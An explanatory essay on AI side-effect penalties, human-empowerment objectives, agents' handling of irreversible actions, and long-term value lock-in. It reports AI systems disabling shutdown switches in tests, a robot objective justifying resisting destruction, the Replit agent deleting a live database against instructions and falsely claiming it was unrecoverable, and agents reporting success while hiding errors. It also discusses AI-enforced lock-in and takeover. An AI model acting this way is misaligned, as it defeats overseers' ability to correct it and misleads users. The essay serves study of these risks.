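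Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas this method also penalizes gains. Designers don't mind if an agent becomes better at the right task, but penalizing gains can discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, it can collect more of every reward by hiding than by doing nothing, so a penalty for losses alone would not deter it from hiding.

Penalizing gains is not enough if the agent compares only the next step. Suppose the single extra reward is 1 for every time step the agent is on, and each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Staying on forever is worth 250. Someone will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The agent can expect 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing, since it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is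 therefore only 1, although the action makes a difference of 250. In the tests, the version that compared only the next step disabled the switch. Comparing outcomes further ahead fixes this but requires a model of how the world will develop.

Krakovna and colleagues also found that penalizing every change rather than only losses could stop an agent from disabling its off switch. They warn that the same penalty can hinder changes people want.

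### Learning reversibility from experience

Both methods date from when researchers mostly tested such ideas in tiny simulated worlds. The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in larger worlds, since even thirty on/off switches have more than a billion possible settings.

In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues tried to learn reversibility from experience instead. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), their model compares two states and predicts whether a change from one to the other is more likely than the reverse. A vase is never whole after it has been broken, so the model learns to treat breaking it as irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* trains a similar classifier to detect when a robot has entered a state it cannot leave, so that the robot can ask a person for help.

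*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the 2021 method for judging only short periods, which misses slow ways of returning to an earlier state, and for using a single cut-off that needs retuning for each environment. The paper replaces the learned prediction with a running estimate of how often the agent manages to return, and adds a way to roll back bad steps. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for work on robots that must learn without a person resetting them.

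A learned estimate depends on what happened in the data, so it may treat opening a door as irreversible if people open it every morning and the recording never shows anyone closing it. Reachability has the opposite weakness because it depends on what is possible. If an agent moves five years of emails into an archive that nobody else knows about, the undiscounted penalty is zero because the agent could restore them at any time, even if nobody ever will.

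Reachability also leaves out some of the losses involved in going back. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a state that is one step away but can only be reached at a large loss. Their measure ignores that loss, so a change may count as reversible even though no one would accept the loss to reverse it.

Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, so the result depends on how the designers describe the world. Suppose they describe a mug as either broken or standing in one of 100 places, and a family's only photo album as either intact or burnt. That makes 202 states. Breaking the mug makes 200 of them unreachable, a penalty of 0.99, while burning the album makes 101 unreachable, a penalty of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning those weights from human feedback, but the measure was partly meant to avoid having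 to find out what people value.

### Measuring what people can still do

These measures track what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. A robot that locks someone in a room and keeps the key can reopen the door, but the person inside cannot.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore propose a robot that tries to preserve and increase human power, by which they mean people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The robot does not try to guess which goal a person actually has. It estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that she would achieve each possible goal *g* if she pursued it, and calculates her power as

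*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*.

If a person can be sure of getting whichever of *k* outcomes she chooses, her power is log₂ *k*, so two certain choices give her 1 bit. The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1 to reward reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, she can get any given outcome with a probability of at most 0.5, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

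The robot then combines power across people and times, giving extra weight where power is lowest. With the parameters in the 2025 paper, taking away someone's last choice between two options outweighs any gain for another person who already has at least that much choice.

#### When the robot binds itself

A person wants a robot to do either task A or task B, and the robot doesn't know which. She can press one of two unlabelled buttons. The robot can do one of the tasks straight away, commit itself to doing A if she presses button 1 and B if she presses button 2, or make no commitment and decide privately how to respond.

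If it just does A, she gets what she wants only if she wanted A, so her power is log₂(1² + 0²) = 0 bits. If it responds to the buttons but hasn't told her how, she has to guess. She succeeds half the time with either goal, so her power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit.

If the robot commits itself and she presses the right button with probability *p*, her power is log₂(2*p*²), which is positive when *p* is more than about 0.71. If she presses the right button nine times in ten, her power is about 0.7 bits, and committing is the best of the three choices. If she presses buttons almost at random, the robot would do better to pick a task itself.

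The commitment gives her control because the robot, once bound, cannot switch the buttons, and she can plan around that. The robot binds itself so that she can direct it, unlike Schelling's house buyer, who binds himself to get more from the seller.

Heitzig and Potham also prove a general result for a robot and one perfectly rational person. If the robot can commit at the start to any complete plan for how it will act in each situation, it can do no better than to commit immediately to the plan it would have followed anyway. The robot acts the same way with or without the commitment, so the person can still achieve whatever she could have achieved without it, and knowing what the robot will do can only help her choose.

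The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. In the 2025 model, the robot assumes that people expect the worst from any action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) reaches a similar result with a weaker assumption, that the person thinks any action the robot hasn't ruled out might happen. But both versions cover only one person. With two people, a commitment that helps one might leave the other with fewer choices.

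This robot also loses nothing by binding itself, because its plan already covers every situation in its model of the world. A real robot will meet situations its designers left out, and then it may need the freedom it gave up. It also couldn't explain such a complicated plan to anyone, so even if the plan were perfect, the robot would have to choose a few simple commitments that people can understand.

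#### Asking before acting

The same robot has a reason to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and makes mistakes equally often when confirming. If the robot obeys at once, it does the wrong thing 10 percent of the time. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts over whenever she doesn't, it does the wrong thing about 1.2 percent of the time.

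Each question also delays the task. In the 2025 calculation, where a person values a result 99 percent as much if it comes one step later, the robot does best to ask twice. In the 2026 paper, which also counts the delay in the round that succeeds, the robot does best to ask only once. In both versions the robot eventually obeys, because if it never did, the person would not have the option of getting what she ordered.

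Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to let people pause it in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. This conflicts with corrigibility and shows how a measure of human power can justify taking a decision away from people. If someone wanted to destroy the robot because its measure was wrong, the robot would already have disabled the button based on that measure.

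Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 method in one small grid world. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but the test did not involve commitments or irreversible actions. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to make the method fail.

### Developers' rules on irreversible action

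Companies that sell language-model agents mostly give them instructions in plain language. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions in autonomous work, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Otherwise, Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices clear and reversible.

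In the constitution, Anthropic also says it expects to let AIs do more on their own as people come to trust them, but it considers giving them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power in society a much larger step. It urges extreme caution with such decisions and wants to avoid them for now wherever possible.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus on individual tasks. Models should minimize side effects, especially harmful or irreversible ones, and tell users about important ones. If an instruction is unclear, they should try to limit the irreversible harm from misunderstanding it.

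Both companies therefore allow irreversible actions and leave the model to judge when one needs approval. Their guidance differs mainly in scope. A model can follow OpenAI's rule by, for example, checking before it deletes a folder. Anthropic's warning about irrevocable power is also meant for people, since companies and governments decide what authority to give an AI.

Some developers also put checks in the software around the model. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, has developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is labeled never irreversible and runs automatically. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a second language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

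The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are only advisory, so an agent can ignore them. It describes a stricter system, *POLAR* (2026), that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

### Whether agents stop and ask

Written rules help only if agents can identify when they apply. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. In one task, the instructions changed from archiving some data to deleting far more of it, which should have suggested a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion and reported success without mentioning that it was permanent. In another, an agent attempted an implausible $5 million transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.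 In a third, an agent sent the general public a message meant for internal analysis. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

The best-known real case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

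The instruction failed to protect the database, but the data was recoverable because the agent hadn't destroyed every copy. Lemkin could still have lost it if he had believed the agent's claim that it was unrecoverable.

### Whether agents repair their mistakes

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied what agents do after making a mistake. They collected 129 errors that language models had made on their own while doing simulated tasks, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. They restored each situation to how it was just after the error and let other models continue from there. Twelve models made 5,760 attempts in total. Some received no help, and others were told that there had been an error, where it was, or how to repair it.

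A complete recovery required the agent to fix the error, leave everything else that mattered intact and finish the task. In the settings with a user, it also had to tell the user about the error. The best model managed this in 16 percent of attempts without help and 27 percent with repair guidance. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix. They found a working repair for 57 and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. Every model failed to correct the same 12 of the errors with a known repair, whatever help it received.

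A completed task often hid an unrepaired error. In one set of simulated apps, agents completed the task in 84 attempts but left the original error in place in 40 of them, including cases where someone had been paid twice. Correcting the error did not guarantee a full recovery either. Of 18 repairable errors in customer-service tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 with guidance but never fully recovered, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered from 13.

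In another group of tasks, telling the models that they had made an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. Repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 attempts, but open-weight models later undid 10 of the 57 corrections they had made with this guidance.

These percentages do not show how often agents make mistakes, because Dokme and colleagues chose only situations that contained one. Each model also had only one attempt at each situation with each kind of help, and the mistake was usually one that another model had made. Even so, it would be unwise to let an agent act freely on the assumption that it can fix its mistakes afterwards.

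### Systems that add an undo button

Developers can give agents software that restores an earlier state, rather than relying on the agents to repair the current one. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's record of its work and the environment it was working in. It also keeps notes from the failed attempt so the agent doesn't repeat it.

Restoring a system to an earlier state also removes any good changes made since then. Suppose an agent breaks a setting on Monday and correctly updates 50 customer records on Tuesday. Going back to Sunday's state repairs the setting but loses the updates. *EvoUndo* (2026) tests a method designed to undo only the bad change to an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. The method succeeded in 81 percent of 300 tests when the later change affected a different part of the harness, but in only 43.7 percent when both changes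 affected the same part.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism for undoing changes in only 27 of 435 works. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

### Why rollback stops at the outside world

Rollback restores only what the system controls. *PROVISO* (2026) describes a "commitment point" between a model proposing an action and the software carrying it out. Stopping the action before that point is easy. Afterwards, the action may have changed something outside the agent's control.

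- If an agent has paid an invoice twice, restoring yesterday's files does not bring the money back. It may even erase the record of the payments, so the agent pays a third time.
- If it has emailed a confidential price list to a competitor, deleting the sent message does not make the competitor forget the prices.
- If it has promised a supplier to buy 12 monitor arms, deleting the promise from its memory does not release the company. The supplier still holds the power of release and may already have bought the parts.

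Quoine could reverse its trades because it controlled both customers' accounts, whereas an ordinary business would have to ask for its money back. Engineers call such a step a compensating action because it is meant to make up for the earlier one without erasing it. A refund, a correction or a renegotiated order is a new transaction, and the other party can refuse it or ask for something in return.

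It therefore makes sense to require approval at the commitment point, and only for actions where a mistake could cause a large loss. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's payments are mistaken, recipients return the money in 70 percent of those cases, and asking a person to check costs 50 cents. Checking a payment of *L* dollars saves 0.01 × 0.3 × *L* on average, so it is worthwhile for payments above about $167. If recipients never returned the money, the threshold would fall to $50. Both figures assume that the person notices every mistake. If she approves hundreds of payments a day and catches only half of the mistakes, each threshold doubles.

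## Lock-in in long-term strategy

People who study long-term strategy worry about lock-in, which could shape the world for millions of years. Many of them expect advanced AI to make lock-in easier, because an AI system could keep enforcing a decision after the people who made it had changed their minds or died.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future, after which far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance.

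Suppose four constitutions each have a 25 percent chance of governing the world in the distant future. If a war then raises the chance of one to 97 percent and leaves the others with 1 percent each, the war has locked in the world's constitution. Human extinction would also be lock-in, as would a wave of space settlers leaving in so many directions that they could never act together again.

The probabilities in this definition are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations. If they were personal guesses, a forecaster could lock in a constitution just by finding out which one was likely to win.

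In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as key aspects of civilization's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it leaves unclear for whom change would be impossible. If people build AIs that dislike a certain change, the AIs may never make it even though they could.

MacAskill raises a similar objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published with Forethought in August 2025. The word "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave, which would exclude the case mentioned earlier of powerful people who could change their society but never want to. MacAskill considers such cases central examples of lock-in. He also rejects the idea that a locked-in society has to stay the same, since it might swing between boom and bust forever. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning that events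 that could easily have gone differently have predictable effects for about as long as civilization lasts.

Lock-in therefore covers both a ruler who cannot withdraw a decision and one who merely will not, although only the first has made an irrevocable commitment. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the definition also does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and is still willing to listen.

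### How an institution could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden and colleagues ask whether an institution could spend millions of years pursuing almost any goal its founders chose. They consider whether this would be technologically feasible, not whether it is likely. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they do not assume superintelligence.

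#### Storing the goal

The founders first need a record of what they want. A written document would preserve too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An AI could instead spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders and then answer questions on their behalf. If scientists learn to copy human brains into software, the founders could leave copies of themselves.

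The record must then survive. Computers occasionally corrupt data, but an institution can keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them to the majority value. Suppose each copy has one chance in 100 billion of flipping each day, and the institution resets the copies once a day for a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 97 percent of the bits have flipped at least once. |
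| 3 | About 880,000 bits are wrong. |
| 5 | There is about 1 chance in 34,000 that any bit is wrong. |

Finnveden and colleagues point out that the error rate falls exponentially as the amount of hardware grows. Long calculations also need error correction, but this brings the total for a calculation of *w* steps to only about *w* log *w* steps. Making a calculation a million times longer, from 10¹² to 10¹⁸ steps, therefore raises the extra work per step by only 50%.

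These results assume that errors happen independently, but a meteor hitting the computer would cause many errors at once. The institution would therefore keep the data in several places. If there are four sites, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed on any day, and the institution replaces a lost site within a day, the chance of losing all four on the same day over a billion years is about 1 in 27,000.

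#### Keeping later systems loyal

A perfect record helps only if the AIs that run the institution follow it. Getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a long-lived institution would face an easier version, because human-level AIs would be enough and, if the institution could ban its competitors, it could use slow and expensive checks. The AIs' values also would not have to match the founders' exactly, since the founders might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with them to many generations of human successors who could each drift further away.

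AIs that start out loyal may still change as they learn. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can shift them. If AI values are similar, error correction will not prevent such changes, because a computer can process new information without error and still end up with different values.

The institution could deal with this by checking later systems against a stored original:

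1. When an important decision comes up, it starts several fresh copies of the original AI.
2. It tells them the relevant facts in different orders, so that the order does not determine the answer.
3. The copies compare their conclusions and decide.
4. Other AIs do the daily work under supervision, and the institution often resets them to a state it has already tested.

If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. It could even forbid philosophy or halt technological progress. That might keep its values stable, but it would also preserve any mistake in them.

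#### Surviving disasters and rivals

Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk held every century, a civilization would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect AIs to be much hardier than people. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks the sun and kills crops, whereas AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

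The argument about human opponents assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Its AIs could do all the essential work, so a strike could not bring it down. They could also watch everyone. In 2022, eight A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Running one AI watcher per person on that hardware would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so even at the slowest rate, the annual cost per person would fall to about $2,400 after 20 years.

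Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go this far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or settling space without permission. Their main exception is an alien civilization, which might be stronger than the institution when the two met.

#### Which steps need aligned AI

| Step | Does it assume that people have solved alignment? | How confident are Finnveden and colleagues? |
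|---|---|---|
| Preserving the goal | Not for the data, but an AI that interprets the data must be aligned. | They call this step solid. |
| Building AIs that pursue it | Yes, because this step is the alignment problem. | Less certain |
| Preventing drift | Yes, because the checks rely on an aligned original. | Less certain; they cannot rule out every source of drift. |
| Surviving natural disasters | Only in that the AIs that rebuild must be loyal. | Solid |
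| Suppressing rivals | Yes, and it also assumes that the institution is already dominant. | Solid, given those assumptions |

They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, so that failure would not keep the future open for humans.

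### An AI-enforced constitution

MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or alliance could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then either give the AGI control of the police and armed forces or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reload the original to check later versions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

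An ordinary constitution depends on judges and soldiers who did not write it, and each new generation of them can stop applying or obeying it. An AI-enforced constitution does not need their cooperation, because the AGI keeps applying the founders' original decision without anyone having to renew it.

Whether this commitment is irrevocable depends on the constitution's rules for amendment. If two thirds of citizens may change it, the AGI will enforce that rule too, and the founders have only given citizens the power to release the AGI. If nobody may change it, the founders lose their power to withdraw as soon as the AGI is strong enough to resist them. If a change needs the founders' consent, it becomes impossible when the last founder dies, just as a friend who has died can no longer release someone from a promise.

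Vague wording would also offer less room for change under an AGI that knew exactly what the founders thought, unless they had told it to follow later standards. American judges, by contrast, have interpreted the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in light of changing standards of decency, so the same words now forbid punishments that the founders accepted. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, warns that a similar problem could arise without a founding moment. If governments let AI systems allocate resources, the values built into those systems in 2026 could outlast the moral views behind them.

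### Why MacAskill expects lasting effects this century

MacAskill responds to the view that the effects of today's actions will eventually fade, except for extinction. He argues that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of space. On those figures, human extinction would leave this part of space empty only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, what matters is which civilization exists and how good it is, and lock-in would determine that too.

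History seems to support the washing-out view, since no regime has lasted more than a small fraction of the time at stake. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that history may be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. MacAskill and Finnveden et al. identify causes of past change and argue that technology could remove each one.

| Cause of change | What could remove it | Reason for doubt |
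|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Medicine that stops ageing, or digital copies of rulers | An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would last only four more years. |
| New generations have new values | Designing AIs, and perhaps children, to share their makers' values | The makers may disagree or want their successors to think for themselves. |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent | Nobody knows how far away this is. |
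| Soldiers or citizens rebel | Loyal AIs in place of soldiers and police | This needs a solution to alignment. |
| Other states invade | A single dominant power, or technology that favours defenders | In the past, such advantages for defenders were temporary. |

People who can rewrite their own beliefs and preferences, like the zealot described earlier, could also keep their values from changing.

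This kind of lock-in can happen without a tyrant. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If each generation can choose what the next one believes, even well-meaning parents might end that progress.

Space settlement could have lasting effects by default. If defenders can always hold a star system, whoever claims it first can keep it indefinitely. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever had the best rockets. MacAskill estimates that sending small craft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Star systems might therefore be allocated soon after AI greatly speeds up industry.

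#### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers do not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Leaders can rule permanently only if their risk of losing power shrinks from term to term, even if the terms get longer. If the risk stays at 10 percent per term, they have a 35 percent chance of completing ten terms, which would last 10,230 years in total, but they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk halves each term, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

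The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone can build a permanent institution. MacAskill even thinks it might turn out to have been the writing of the American constitution, if the United States leads the development of superintelligence and then bases AI-enforced institutions on the framers' liberal values.

#### How much this century might decide

Overall, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Suppose events this century will make the future either 10 points better or 10 points worse, and later events will make it 14 points better or worse, with even chances each time. This century then accounts for 100 of a total variance of 296, or about a third, and later events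 account for the larger share.

The figure is MacAskill's judgment, and he does not derive it from data or a model. There is no agreed scale for the value of the future, and there are no earlier cases to check the figure against. The figure also depends on how soon AI speeds up its own development. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he puts the chance that such an intelligence explosion starts within 10 years at more than one in three.

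### Singletons and irrecoverable catastrophes

The dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-In* is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a version in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than humanity and takes over.

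A singleton can cause lock-in because it removes the outside competition that has forced earlier governments to change. MacAskill adds that a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees, and that the people most likely to seize such power are more likely than average to be cruel. But lock-in is not inevitable, since a world government could hold elections, and even a dictator might reconsider or give up power.

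Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse or a dystopia that people can never escape. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test of permanence to people who survive but lose control to AI. Their loss is permanent only if they can no longer influence important decisions and have no realistic way to regain that influence. This could happen without anyone choosing it, because decisions to hand tasks to AI might each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people could object.

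If some mistakes are impossible to correct, humanity has a reason to think before acting. Ord proposes three stages, starting with "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Humanity would then work out what it wants, during a period he calls the long reflection. It would try to achieve its potential only after that. Ord has suggested that the long reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested a million years.

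### Would values really stay fixed?

In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that MacAskill's earlier book on the subject, *What We Owe the Future*, confuses two processes. In one, a single power with stable values takes over the world and stops everyone else from changing. In the other, many groups compete, and the values that help their holders spread eventually become the most common.

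Hanson thinks MacAskill relies too much on the fact that AIs need not die. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it stops working properly over time. Immortality is also not enough to take over the world. Until recently, biologists thought bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. Hanson therefore argues that lock-in depends on one power keeping its values stable and defeating all the others. The only scenario he finds in MacAskill's book that might produce this is Bostrom's sudden takeover, which he considers unlikely.

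*AGI and Lock-In* offers a partial reply. A firm cannot bring back its founders as they were on the day it opened, ask them about a new product and reset any employee who disagrees, but an institution run by AIs could do something similar. Lock-in does not require Bostrom's scenario either, since the world's major powers could agree to set up a dominant institution together. MacAskill's 2025 essay adds that if AI accelerates growth, a country with a small lead could soon become far stronger than the rest. But all of these replies assume either that alignment is solved or that power is highly concentrated, so they do not show that lock-in is likely.

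#### Learning

The checks against a stored original work best when the copies make different mistakes. Suppose 101 copies vote on whether to accept a persuasive but false argument, and each has a 10 percent chance of being fooled. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will practically never be wrong. But the copies come from the same original, and if one such argument in ten exploits a weakness they all have, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time, however many copies vote. Giving the copies different information may help, but it cannot remove a weakness in the original.

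Upgrades also make it difficult to keep a guarantee in place. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses guarantees the United States might give other countries about its AI, considers a system that refuses to help build a successor unless the successor keeps the same guarantee. It concludes that steering AI reliably across many generations is presumably even harder than steering one system. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. A 99 percent chance of surviving 1,000 generations would require that no more than about one handover in 100,000 fail.

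Such a guarantee also conflicts with corrigibility, because developers could not correct a goal that nobody can change. An institution could avoid the problem of upgrades by never improving its AIs, provided nobody else improved theirs.

#### Competition

A reader of MacAskill's summary asks what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might fight, or some might create successors unlike themselves, and natural selection would then continue. Even a slight disadvantage could matter. If two groups started at the same size and one grew by 2 percent a year while the other grew by 1.9 percent, the first would be about 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years.

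One reply is that selection favours some values over others only if they affect how well a group competes, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AIs might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. Another is that selection needs resources to change hands. If every star system has an owner who can defend it, a group whose values are slightly better suited to growth has nowhere to expand. Neither equal ability nor secure ownership is certain, so a world with several powers could keep changing for much longer than a world with one.

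Hanson also expects any power that came to dominate Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This would rule out permanent control but not lock-in, because Finnveden and colleagues also count value lock-in that lasts for millions of years.

### Objections to the long reflection

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that nobody could stop irreversible change for centuries without a very powerful world government. Big changes often result from many small, local choices that add up over a few decades until they are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this kind of change would require control over almost everything, whereas preventing nuclear war requires control over only a few dangerous activities. People would also get used to only discussing values, and if any small group could veto an end to the discussion, the long reflection might last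 forever.

Ord rejected this as a straw man in July 2026, in the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026). He wrote that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and to use narrower and safer tools in the meantime. He would also avoid giving the reflection a formal structure, since philosophy and morality have advanced without one for 3,000 years.

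According to Ord, both men imagined the long reflection taking place before superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's description in *Quotes about the long reflection*, in which humanity already has "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". The description still supports Ord's main point, because MacAskill rules out moving to the stars but not ordinary change.

The narrower proposal needs much less control than Hanson fears, but it still needs some. If a single group could build superintelligence or launch settlers without permission, somebody would have to stop every group from doing so until the reflection ended. In *The Precipice*, Ord hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough, and warns that a world with a single point of control could lock in bad values.

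*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a problem with the plan for humanity to become secure first and then reflect before making permanent choices. Becoming secure might itself require permanent choices, such as setting up a world government.

Wei Dai, who wrote the 2026 post, doubts that more time to think would be enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realize how bad they are, are easy to manipulate, and care more about status than they admit. He proposes a "Long Self-Correction", in which humanity would try to fix these flaws before building extremely powerful technology. He hopes this can work because people have slowly made progress on these flaws before, though nobody fully understands how.

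Dai also thinks that humanity cannot be secure until most of this work is done, because people with these flaws might end the process too early or get stuck in a bad set of values. Ord agrees with much of Dai's diagnosis but would reduce the most urgent risks first. He expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. If Dai is right that people are overconfident about their own judgment, they may be poor at noticing these traps.

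### The lock-in paradox

Leaving everything open is also an unstable policy. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that some group locks in its values, the chance that this has happened is 63 percent after 1,000 years and more than 99 percent after 5,000. To keep the future open, somebody has to hold the annual risk close to zero for as long as the danger lasts. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people would have to make some institutions and ideas permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

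Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every cause of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently forbid anyone to seize control of the world but leave all other laws to the voters. Someone would have to decide in advance which causes of change were legitimate, and that decision would be very hard to revisit.

Hanson thinks this solution is more dangerous than the problem. A central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could use that strength to impose its own values, and he expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He suspects that many people who favour such a power are sure they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly points out that a technical method for permanently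 binding AIs to respect state sovereignty could also bind them to a malicious principle.

Which side is right depends on how likely the guardian is to go wrong. Suppose the chance of a bad lock-in is 60 percent without a guardian and 10 percent with a working one, but a corrupted guardian always causes a bad lock-in. Creating the guardian is then worthwhile if the chance of corruption is below about 56 percent. If the chance of a bad lock-in without a guardian were only 20 percent, the limit would be about 11 percent. Hanson thinks that a takeover is unlikely and that central power is very dangerous, so he would reject the guardian. MacAskill thinks that unchecked competition would favour whichever ideology built the strongest army and suppressed the others, so he would accept some central control.

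## Whether some binding agreements should be made early

People who worry about lock-in usually advise humanity to put off large, lasting commitments until it understands more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for an exception. Waiting usually keeps options open, but some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so waiting can rule them out. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

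### Deals that depend on not knowing

Forethought describes three kinds of deal that people might make before an intelligence explosion. The deals differ in what the parties don't know:

- **Who will get more.** Two countries racing to develop AI agree on how to divide future resources before either knows which of them would win.
- **How much there will be.** Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with even odds. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it. He promises her 30 if there is plenty, and she promises him 8 if there isn't. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and he faces a gamble between 70 and 18 instead of 100 and 10.
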